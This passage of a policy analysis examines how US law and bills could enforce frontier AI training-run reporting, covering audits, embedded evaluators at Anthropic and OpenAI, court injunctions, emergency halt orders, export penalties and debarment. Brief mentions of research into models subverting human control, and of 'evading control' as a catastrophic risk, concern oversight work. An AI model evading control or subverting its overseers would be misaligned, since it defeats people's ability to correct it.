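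### The powers in current law and bills

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give officials the most direct access. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce could inspect and obtain books, records and audit materials, take testimony under oath, issue subpoenas and order a developer to produce what it had left out. If the developer refused, the Secretary would refer the case to the Attorney General to seek a court order.

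The bill's subpoena and inspection powers cover only material relevant to its duty to report incidents and dangerous capabilities within seven days, so they would cover a compute log only if it bore on an incident or such a capability. The bill mentions inspecting records but not entering premises, so inspectors would have no clear right to count chips. Subpoenas can seek records from a developer or another person "subject to this section", and a cloud provider or power company could argue that it is neither.

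The bill also bars the use of a submitted report as evidence in civil or criminal cases against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Sponsors presumably want companies to report freely. But the bar might prevent prosecutors from introducing a false report as evidence when they charge a developer with lying to a federal agency.

Illinois instead relies on auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers only one section of the Act, which deals mainly with safety frameworks, release reports and misleading statements. Incident reports fall under a different section, so the audit requirement does not cover them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit more broadly, as covering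 compliance with the Act's obligations.

The audit does not specifically cover compute, but an auditor would have good reason to ask about training compute, because it determines which of a developer's models are frontier models and the framework must apply to all of them. An auditor who accepted the developer's own list would miss any model the developer hid.

The auditor sees unredacted material, but state officials might not. The developer sends the state a redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a violation would need some other legal power to obtain the full version.

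The FRONTIER Act has no agency subpoena or site-inspection clause, so it too depends on outsiders. Under the U.S. House text, large developers would undergo an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives them a redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send Commerce the unredacted copy.

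Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refused would owe up to $1 million a day. The verifier would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. Commerce could order an extra assessment if it thought one was needed to check earlier findings or monitor a significant change in risk.

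| Power | Who examines the records | What officials can see | Use for checking compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce officials | Records relevant to the duty to report incidents | Only if compute bears on an incident or dangerous capability |
| Illinois audit | Auditor whom the developer hires | Redacted report | To decide which models the law covers |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Auditor whom the developer hires | Redacted report, and perhaps the full one | To decide which models the law covers |
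| FRONTIER Act verification | Licensed verifier whom the developer hires | Full report and supporting materials on request | Where reasonably necessary to assess risk |

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers come closest to what a reporting duty would need, because officials could trace a finding back to its evidence. Congress would only have to add checking compute totals to the verifiers' task. But the daily fine for refusing access could conflict with *Patel*. A developer that spent 90 days contesting a demand in good faith would risk up to $90 million in fines, and could argue that the fines punish it for seeking review. The government might reply that a private verifier is not conducting a government search, but that argument might not succeed, because in 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. Congress could avoid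 the dispute by pausing the fine while a court considers a reasonable objection.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have given outsiders internal access without a law that requires it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were starting to receive access like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents.

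OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI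 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

These evaluators study how models behave and how the companies manage risk. Neither company has asked them to add up training compute for the government, and Anthropic lists compute among the commercially sensitive information it can't share publicly. The arrangements are more useful as a test of whether outsiders can work inside a developer without leaking secrets. If METR's staff can do so at Anthropic, among its engineers, other developers will find it harder to argue that a government inspector could not.

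### Independence, trade secrets and security

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

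A statute can fix revocable access by making it illegal for a developer to shut out a licensed verifier. Staffing and auditors' ties to developers are harder to fix by law. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bars pay that depends on the result, but its text does not mention friendships. Auditors will also want to be hired again the next year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, may have its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

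The best way to keep auditors independent is for the regulator to choose them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The regulator can also use its own inspectors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to US nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors since 1978. A plant can't dismiss these inspectors, but people who spend years at one site may come to sympathize with its managers.

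Compute records can expose trade secrets, because parameter and token counts reveal a lot about how a company builds its models. Chip counts and hours reveal little that a rival could use. An inspector can examine the sensitive figures on the developer's premises and report only the total compute, or only whether it exceeds the threshold. The House bills also exempt much of this material from public-records requests. If officials published secrets they had promised to protect, the developer might be entitled to compensation, as the Supreme Court recognized in a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data.

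Redactions can also hide the facts that matter. METR addressed this problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. A reporting law could require every auditor to sign a similar statement.

Developers can fairly object that each additional person with access increases the risk of spying and theft. Checks on compute can largely avoid this risk because inspectors need logs and bills, not a copy of the model's weights. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits protect secrets, but they leave the auditor without evidence to show a court if the developer later changes a log. The auditor could instead leave with a digital fingerprint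 of each log, a short code calculated from its contents. The code reveals nothing useful about the training run, and if anyone alters the log, a code recalculated from it will no longer match the auditor's.

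## Court orders and emergency orders to halt a training run

If officials find an unreported training run while it is still going, they can seek a fine and also ask a court for an injunction requiring the developer to file the missing report, or to stop training until it files. If the halt is based on the danger of the model, filing a complete report does not lift it. The developer may first have to change the model or improve its security.

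### When courts grant injunctions

A court does not have to issue an injunction just because someone has broken the law. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), the Supreme Court listed four things a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case:

- The plaintiff is likely to win.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment or ruling cannot undo.
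- The balance of hardships favors it.
- The order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups argued that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement before training with sonar that might injure whales. A lower court ordered the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction because the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the animals. It added that the groups claimed only that the Navy had to prepare a statement, so a court could order the statement and let the training continue.

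In *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006), the Court confirmed a similar test for a permanent injunction, which follows a final ruling. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury and that remedies such as money damages are inadequate. The lower court had been granting patent holders injunctions almost automatically once they proved infringement.

Many statutes authorize injunctions, but courts usually read them as letting the judge decide whether to issue one. The wartime price-control law in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) provided that an injunction or other order "shall be granted" once the government showed a violation. Investigators checked seven departments of a Washington store and found about 3,700 overcharges. The store had also left some 400 items out of its required filings. It had acted in good faith, corrected the mistakes at once and expanded its price-control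 office to 28 people. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could consider all this and did not have to issue an injunction, because injunctions exist "to deter, not to punish".

*Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) arose because the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without a water-pollution permit. The trial judge ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the bombing continue, and the Supreme Court held that he had the power to do so. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which it had stopped a dam that would have wiped out a species of fish. The Endangered Species Act flatly banned that result, so only an injunction could achieve the law's purpose.

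A government agency seeking a preliminary injunction must meet the same test as any other party unless Congress clearly provides an easier one. In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board argued that it only had to show that its legal theory was substantial and not frivolous. Eight justices rejected this argument (Mann, *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute*). Justice Jackson objected that Congress had already limited the courts' discretion in labor disputes.

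Some older decisions are more favorable to the government. In 1982 a federal court stopped a landowner from filling part of Lake Huron without a permit, and did not require a clear showing of irreparable injury, according to ELR's *United States v. Lofgren*. That reasoning would be hard to defend after *Winter* and *Starbucks*.

### An unreported run in progress

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case planned a 100-day run, and officials discover it on day 40. The $1 billion of compute works out to $10 million a day. On the earlier assumption about sales, each day of delay costs about another $13.7 million. A pause would therefore cost up to $23.7 million a day, about 470 times what the developer would spend on the paperwork in a year.

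The pause would destroy very little work. Developers regularly save a model's state, including its current parameters, so that they can resume after a breakdown. If this developer saves once an hour, an abrupt stop would waste at most an hour of computing, worth about $420,000. An order that allowed time for a final save could avoid even that loss. The developer could also use the idle chips for other work. If that work recovered the chips' whole cost, the pause would cost only the $13.7 million a day in delayed sales.

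The government is irreparably harmed if it loses its chance to act before training ends. A fine paid two years later would not undo that harm. An order to file within three days would largely prevent it, since 57 days of training would remain. The case for a pause is stronger if officials discover the run on day 90. Under the BIS proposal, a developer had 30 days to answer questions, so training would finish before the answers arrived. Even then, a judge might prefer to shorten that deadline to five days rather than halt training.

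Proving that harm is likely is harder, because the evidence about the model would have been in the report that the developer did not file. Without it, officials may be able to show only that the run is large. Under *Winter*, a possibility of harm is not enough. Justice Ginsburg's dissent would have allowed a plaintiff who was very likely to win to show a smaller likelihood of harm. That approach would suit an unreported run better.

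A halt also looks too expensive for a missing form. The expected harm from a late report, estimated earlier at $10 million, would justify a pause of only about ten hours, and ten times that harm would justify about four days. A court would probably order the developer to file quickly and let the run continue, as in the two Navy cases.

The case for halting the run is stronger if the developer ignores that order. The developer could end the stop at any time by filing, so it would have little basis to object to the cost. Delay also matters more here than in *Romero-Barcelo*, where the Navy applied for its permit in December 1979 and still did not have one 18 months later. A developer allowed to continue for that long could finish five 100-day runs.

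Congress could write this sequence into a reporting law. Once officials proved that a run was above the threshold and unreported, the court would have to order the developer to report it within three days. If the developer missed that deadline, the court would have to stop the run without requiring proof of irreparable harm. After *Hecht*, the word "shall" would not be enough to bind the court, so the law should name the parts of the usual test that it removes.

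Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Attorney General could seek an injunction "ensuring compliance" with the reporting duties, but the judge would keep discretion over whether to grant it. The bill also forbids a large developer to develop a frontier model without a current registration. That ban would not necessarily force a judge to halt a training run, since the water-pollution law in *Romero-Barcelo* also banned discharges without a permit and the Navy was allowed to continue them. A developer could in any case end the violation in an afternoon by registering and paying a fee.

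### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a training run without first going to court. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Failing to report is not a ground for such an order.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

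The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The table shows the longest timetable for a first pair of orders.

| Days after the developer receives the provisional order | Step |
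|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, so requesting a hearing early can shorten it. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Each renewal of a final order lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed.

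Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an order, and except for constitutional claims, only after the order became final. The court could set aside an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. A 45-day halt would cost the hypothetical developer up to $1.07 billion before any judge looked at the evidence. The halt would still be worth that cost if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by just over one percentage point.

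If a developer disobeyed, the Attorney General could ask the same court for an order to comply. The court would have to grant it without requiring proof of irreparable harm or proof that other remedies are inadequate. The statute in *Starbucks* lacked such a clear command. The clause does not mention the balance of hardships or the public interest, so a developer might argue that the judge can still weigh them. The developer could not use the enforcement case to reargue whether a final order was valid.

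Section 8 would be of little use against a secret run. An order has to identify the model and describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", which officials cannot do for a model they know nothing about. A developer's silence is not evidence of any particular danger, though it might suggest that the developer has something to hide. Officials might learn more from the licensed verifiers that very large developers must hire. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

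Section 8 could make it harder to stop an unreported run through the ordinary courts. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to substantially restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Attorney General asked a court to halt a run until the developer filed a report, and tried to prove irreparable harm by showing that the model was dangerous, the developer could reply that the government was really acting because of the danger and had to use section 8. Congress could prevent this by stating that section 8 does not limit injunctions to enforce reporting duties.

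### Making a halt effective

Violating an emergency order would bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum. But the pause costs the hypothetical developer up to $23.7 million a day. If it expected to sell the model eventually, it could lose less money by continuing to train and paying the fine, even if it was certain to be caught. The threat of prison is therefore more important. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

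Disobeying a court's injunction is contempt. In civil contempt, a judge can impose daily fines or jail the person responsible until the order is obeyed. These fines have no fixed statutory cap, so a judge can raise them until they exceed what the company gains by refusing. Criminal contempt punishes a past violation and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

In 2023 a judge fined Twitter for delay in handing over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The fine started at $50,000 a day, doubled daily, and totaled $350,000 by the time the company complied. On the same schedule, the hypothetical developer would owe $25.6 million for the tenth day alone, more than the cost of pausing, and about $51 million in total by then.

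Large contempt fines can require a jury trial. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that a miners' union was entitled to one before a state court fined it $52 million for violating an injunction during a strike. Fines for not filing a report are easier to defend as civil, because the company can stop them by filing it. Fines for each day of forbidden training look more like punishment for what the company has already done.

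A developer might try to continue the run abroad. At 16 bytes per parameter, the saved state of a model with 2 trillion parameters would take up 32 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about seven hours. The developer would still need a large cluster there, but it might already own or rent one.

An injunction binds a US company even if it moves the run to computers elsewhere. It also binds the company's officers and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. Section 8 similarly covers affiliates, successors and people with notice of the order who act together with the developer, which could include a cloud provider. Unless the order provides otherwise, Section 8 also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

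These rules are weaker against a foreign buyer with no US business, because an American court has little to seize and nobody to jail. Export penalties such as a denial order might reach the buyer's suppliers. The final save that lets a developer pause a run without losing much progress also makes the run easy to move, so the safest first order would forbid any transfer of the saved state and require the developer to keep a copy for inspectors.

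### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In their complaint, the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe.

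The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the defendants' unlawful practices include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. When Bot Mutiny published the report on November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

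The groups are asking for a halt because of danger, so the case will not decide whether a court can stop a run over a missing report. They also face obstacles that a government plaintiff would not. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, though California's highest court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting its resources to fight the practice. California courts also presume that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant, but only when the plaintiff is a government body that is likely to win and is enforcing a law that specifically provides for injunctions.

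The FRONTIER Act might not block a suit like this one, because Section 8 restricts only federal officials and the bill preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. A state judge could therefore have more freedom than the President to halt a dangerous model.

### Mistakes, politics and free speech

Officials could wrongly halt a run if they counted operations that the law excludes or misread an alarming test result. A mistaken ten-day halt would cost the hypothetical developer up to $237 million, which it probably could not recover. Private plaintiffs in federal court normally have to post security to cover losses from a wrongful preliminary injunction, but the federal government does not. If the order is over a missing report, the developer can file under protest and resume training, but a mistaken finding of danger is more serious. Congress could reduce the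 cost by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week, using sealed evidence if necessary.

The power to halt a model could also be used for political ends. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can fire at will, could suspend a critic's model while leaving a supporter's alone. Section 8 requires the Secretary to consult the official in charge of AI security, but not to get that official's agreement. It also requires a copy of every order to reach Congress within three days, and bars a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Final orders must be published, with redactions, but provisional ones need not be. These safeguards don't cover a private threat to issue an order, which might be enough to make a company give in. An order to file a report is harder to abuse, since it depends on a count of operations and a date.

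Developers could also argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. Courts are very reluctant to block speech in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they have also let the government regulate what code does, as opposed to what it expresses. Stopping a computing job above a numerical threshold fits well within that power.

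The argument is stronger against an order that suspends a model because of its output, such as instructions for making a weapon. The government's best precedent for such an order is a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. That precedent is weak because the government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

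## Export-control penalties and exclusion from trade or contracts

BIS, the agency that would have collected reports on training runs, already fines technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars for breaking export rules. It can also bar a company from trade in American goods, and other agencies can refuse to buy from it. Either kind of exclusion can cost a company more than most of the fines in the AI bills. It also hurts innocent suppliers and customers, which may include the government.

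### Penalties in export law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies need a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, or to supply foreign companies on the Entity List, a blacklist kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The act's *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. § 4819, allows a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, for each violation. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. That is about four minutes of revenue for the hypothetical developer, so for a large company the limit of twice the transaction's value matters far more.

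BIS can impose civil penalties for any violation without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law, though a few offenses, such as acting "with intent to evade" the rules, require a particular state of mind. Only criminal penalties depend on willfulness, and they reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction under the export rules and makes it illegal for anyone else to take part in one with it. Officials can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days, without first hearing from the company, to stop an imminent or ongoing violation. BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years after certain convictions, including a conviction under section 1001 for lying to a federal agency. A developer convicted of giving BIS a false compute figure could therefore lose its export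 privileges, even if the training run involved no exports.

The Act already penalizes failures to file reports, but only reports that the export rules require. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) includes a reporting condition for some US-owned data centers abroad. A training run inside the United States is not an export, so Congress would need to extend the Act or pass a similar law to penalize failures to report one.

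Under the Act's ban on false statements, a statement to the Commerce Department counts as "continuing in effect" after the company makes it. This wording would be worth copying because, combined with a daily fine, it would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act, under which a court could treat a false report as a violation lasting a single day.

### The Seagate settlement

In August 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, to goods made abroad with certain American technology. Only three companies could make hard disk drives, and two of them publicly stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, kept selling, and its finance chief said in September that the company did not seem to need a license.

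The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* traces the mistake to Seagate's misreading of the rule, which covered the whole manufacturing process. Seagate looked for American technology only in the last stage. The equipment in its factories included a restricted laser system for inspecting disks for defects.

Seagate profited from the mistake, as its drive sales to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. It later approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for Huawei. In January 2021 an equipment supplier warned Seagate that the new restrictions covered the supplier's machines, but Seagate kept shipping until late September. BIS counted 429 violations, involving 7.4 million drives worth $1.105 billion.

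In April 2023 Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, the largest penalty BIS had imposed without a parallel case by another agency. The penalty came to about $40 per drive, compared with an average sale price of $149. It was 14% of the $2.2 billion maximum, which was set at twice the value of the drives.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) justifies the fine on the grounds that it was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's profit from the sales, which puts that estimate below $150 million. If the chance of a sanction were 20%, a fine would have to exceed $750 million to deter a $150 million gain, and BIS had the power to impose one that large. But Seagate had publicly announced its plans and was taking business from its two rivals, so it was probably much more likely to be caught than a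 developer hiding a training run.

Seagate is paying the fine in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. By December 2026, 13 instalments, totalling $195 million, had fallen due. If the instalments carry no interest, spreading them out reduced the fine's value on the day of the settlement to about $260 million, at a discount rate of 5% a year.

The settlement also required three audits of Seagate's export compliance, the first by an outside consultant. BIS added a five-year denial order but suspended it. If Seagate misses a payment or an audit, BIS can put the order into effect. Otherwise, the order lapses after five years. A suspended order doesn't disrupt business for the company or its customers as long as the company complies with the settlement. It also gives a rich company a much stronger reason to pay than interest on late instalments would.

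### Settlements in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, admitted selling to a Chinese military university through an alias. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) describes signs that Cadence should have noticed, such as equipment installed on the university's campus. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a criminal case. The combined penalties and forfeiture totaled more than $140.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

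Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, settled in February 2026 for the maximum penalty, twice the transaction value. It had sent machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 illegal shipments. Applied Materials (2026) attributed them to its misunderstanding of the rules. Seagate's violations had also been attributed to a misunderstanding, but the Applied Materials settlement shows that such a mistake does not guarantee a lower penalty. The employees and executives responsible have left the company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

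Bosch, a German engineering company, paid far less for four years of sales to Huawei, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

| Company and year | Value of the goods | Civil fine | Fine as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.105 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | $95 million | 2.1 |
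| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72.4 million | $36 million | 0.5 |

Cadence could owe slightly more than twice the total value because the maximum applies to each violation separately, and for a small shipment the fixed sum is more than twice the value. In 2024 BIS revised its guidelines to tie penalties more closely to transaction value. The guidelines also allow lower penalties, including for companies that disclose their own violations.

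Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, testified to a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the Act's fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Whether even the maximum fine is too low depends on the profit margin. If profit is a share m of the sale price, a fine of twice the price deters when the chance of a sanction is above m / 2. Seagate's margin on the Huawei sales was under 14%, so the maximum fine would have deterred Seagate at a chance of about 7%. A software company that keeps 80% of the price would need to face a 40% chance. Peters's complaint is therefore much stronger for software than for hardware.

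A House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, whichever is greater. For the software company, that would halve the necessary chance to 20%. A committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that bills to raise the fines were still pending in September.

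### Doubling the cost of a training run

An unreported training run has no sale whose value a court could double. If Congress applied the export penalties unchanged to a reporting duty, a developer that trained on its own chips would argue that its violation involved no transaction. If that argument succeeded, the maximum penalty would be $374,474. Congress would have to name a substitute for the transaction value, and the closest one is the cost of the run's compute.

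Twice the cost of the hypothetical developer's run is $2 billion, or 4% of its annual revenue. With a 20% chance of a sanction, a fine of that size would deter a breach that gains the developer up to $400 million. It is the first fine based on an existing US formula that comes close to deterring the larger of the two breaches.

In practice the developer might expect a fine below the maximum. If BIS asked for the same share of the maximum as it did from Seagate, the fine would be about $272 million and would deter violations that gained the developer up to $54 million. At Bosch's share, the fine would be about $500 million and would deter violations that gained it up to $100 million. The fine would reach the full $2 billion only if BIS treated the developer as it treated Applied Materials.

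The cost of a run is also a weaker measure of what the developer did wrong. In the export cases, the sale itself was illegal, so its value is some indication of the harm. Training a model is legal, and an expensive run is not necessarily dangerous. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run just above 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so the maximum fine would be $278 million even if the model were more dangerous than one that cost $1 billion.

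A fine of twice the cost is also easier to challenge as excessive under *Bajakajian*, especially if it punishes an honest miscount, which a law without a knowledge requirement would cover. Export law leaves it to the Commerce Department, which may set standards that account for culpability, so a reporting law that copied export law should reserve fines of twice the cost for deliberate concealment.

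Copying the procedure would be risky as well. BIS imposes fines after an agency hearing, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission did before *Jarkesy*. Courts have long allowed officials to decide many disputes over foreign trade without a jury. That tradition may protect export fines, but it would not protect a fine for a training run in Texas.

### ZTE and the limits of severity

BIS activated a suspended denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In March 2017 the company had agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping American goods to Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million, and BIS suspended the rest, along with a seven-year denial order, on condition that ZTE complied with the agreement.

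ZTE then lied to BIS by saying it had disciplined the employees involved. It had taken no action against 35 of them, Lincoln Daily News reported. On April 15, 2018, BIS put the ban into effect through its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order* (2018). ZTE depended on American chips and software, and in May it announced that its main operations had stopped.

The ban lasted 89 days. Under a new settlement, ZTE had to replace its entire board and senior leadership and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS, according to Thompson Hine (2018). ZTE also paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if ZTE broke the agreement again. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, the day the U.S. Department of Commerce published *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

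Trump may have lifted the ban more for diplomatic reasons than because of the damage it caused. It had disrupted ZTE's American suppliers, and Trump complained publicly about lost jobs in China, but his trade adviser, Peter Navarro, said that Trump lifted it as a goodwill gesture to President Xi Jinping. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) records that members of both parties wanted to restore the ban. In 89 days, it had secured $1.4 billion for the government and a new management team at ZTE, which had already lied during an earlier settlement.

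An American frontier developer would have at least as many defenders as ZTE had. If officials are likely to back down, the expected penalty falls in proportion. A $500 million fine that officials always impose after proving a breach deters as much as a $10 billion exclusion that they impose one time in 20. Developers would also know which of their models the government uses, so they could judge whether a threat was serious.

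The escrow account avoids much of this problem. After a developer's first deliberate breach, officials could require it to deposit $2 billion for ten years, which it would lose if it hid another run. Officials could carry out that threat more easily because taking the deposit would not interrupt anyone's service.

A denial order would affect an American developer differently from ZTE because it restricts exports. The developer could probably still buy chips in the United States and train on them there, but it could not send chips to its data centers abroad. Export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. For a laboratory with many foreign engineers, losing the right to share technical information with them could be worse than losing the overseas data centers.

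### Suspension and debarment

The government can also stop buying from a company. The main rulebook for federal purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, provides for debarment and suspension. Debarment excludes a company from new contracts for a set period, generally no longer than three years. Suspension excludes it temporarily while an investigation or court case continues. An exclusion by one agency normally applies across the executive branch.

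To debar a company, the government must usually show that a ground for debarment more likely than not exists. To suspend one, it needs only "adequate evidence" and an immediate need to act. The grounds for debarment include a conviction for making false statements and any other cause serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it as a contractor now. A conviction for lying about a training run would clearly be a ground for debarment, but filing a true report 300 days late might not be.

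Both measures are meant to protect the government, and the regulation forbids officials from using them as punishment. A company can therefore avoid debarment by showing that it has changed. Suppose the hypothetical developer's executives hid the run, and the board then dismissed them and hired an outside auditor. An agency could reasonably decide that the company was now a safe supplier, even though the breach was deliberate and profitable. A fine could still be imposed after such changes, because its purpose is to make the breach unprofitable.

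Existing contracts can usually continue during an exclusion, and an agency head can approve new ones for a compelling reason. These exceptions matter most when there are few suppliers. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units after the company obtained a competitor's confidential documents while competing for rocket launches. The Air Force also took about $1 billion of launches away from Boeing, which left the military more dependent on Lockheed Martin, the only other large supplier. The suspension ended after 20 months.

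### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

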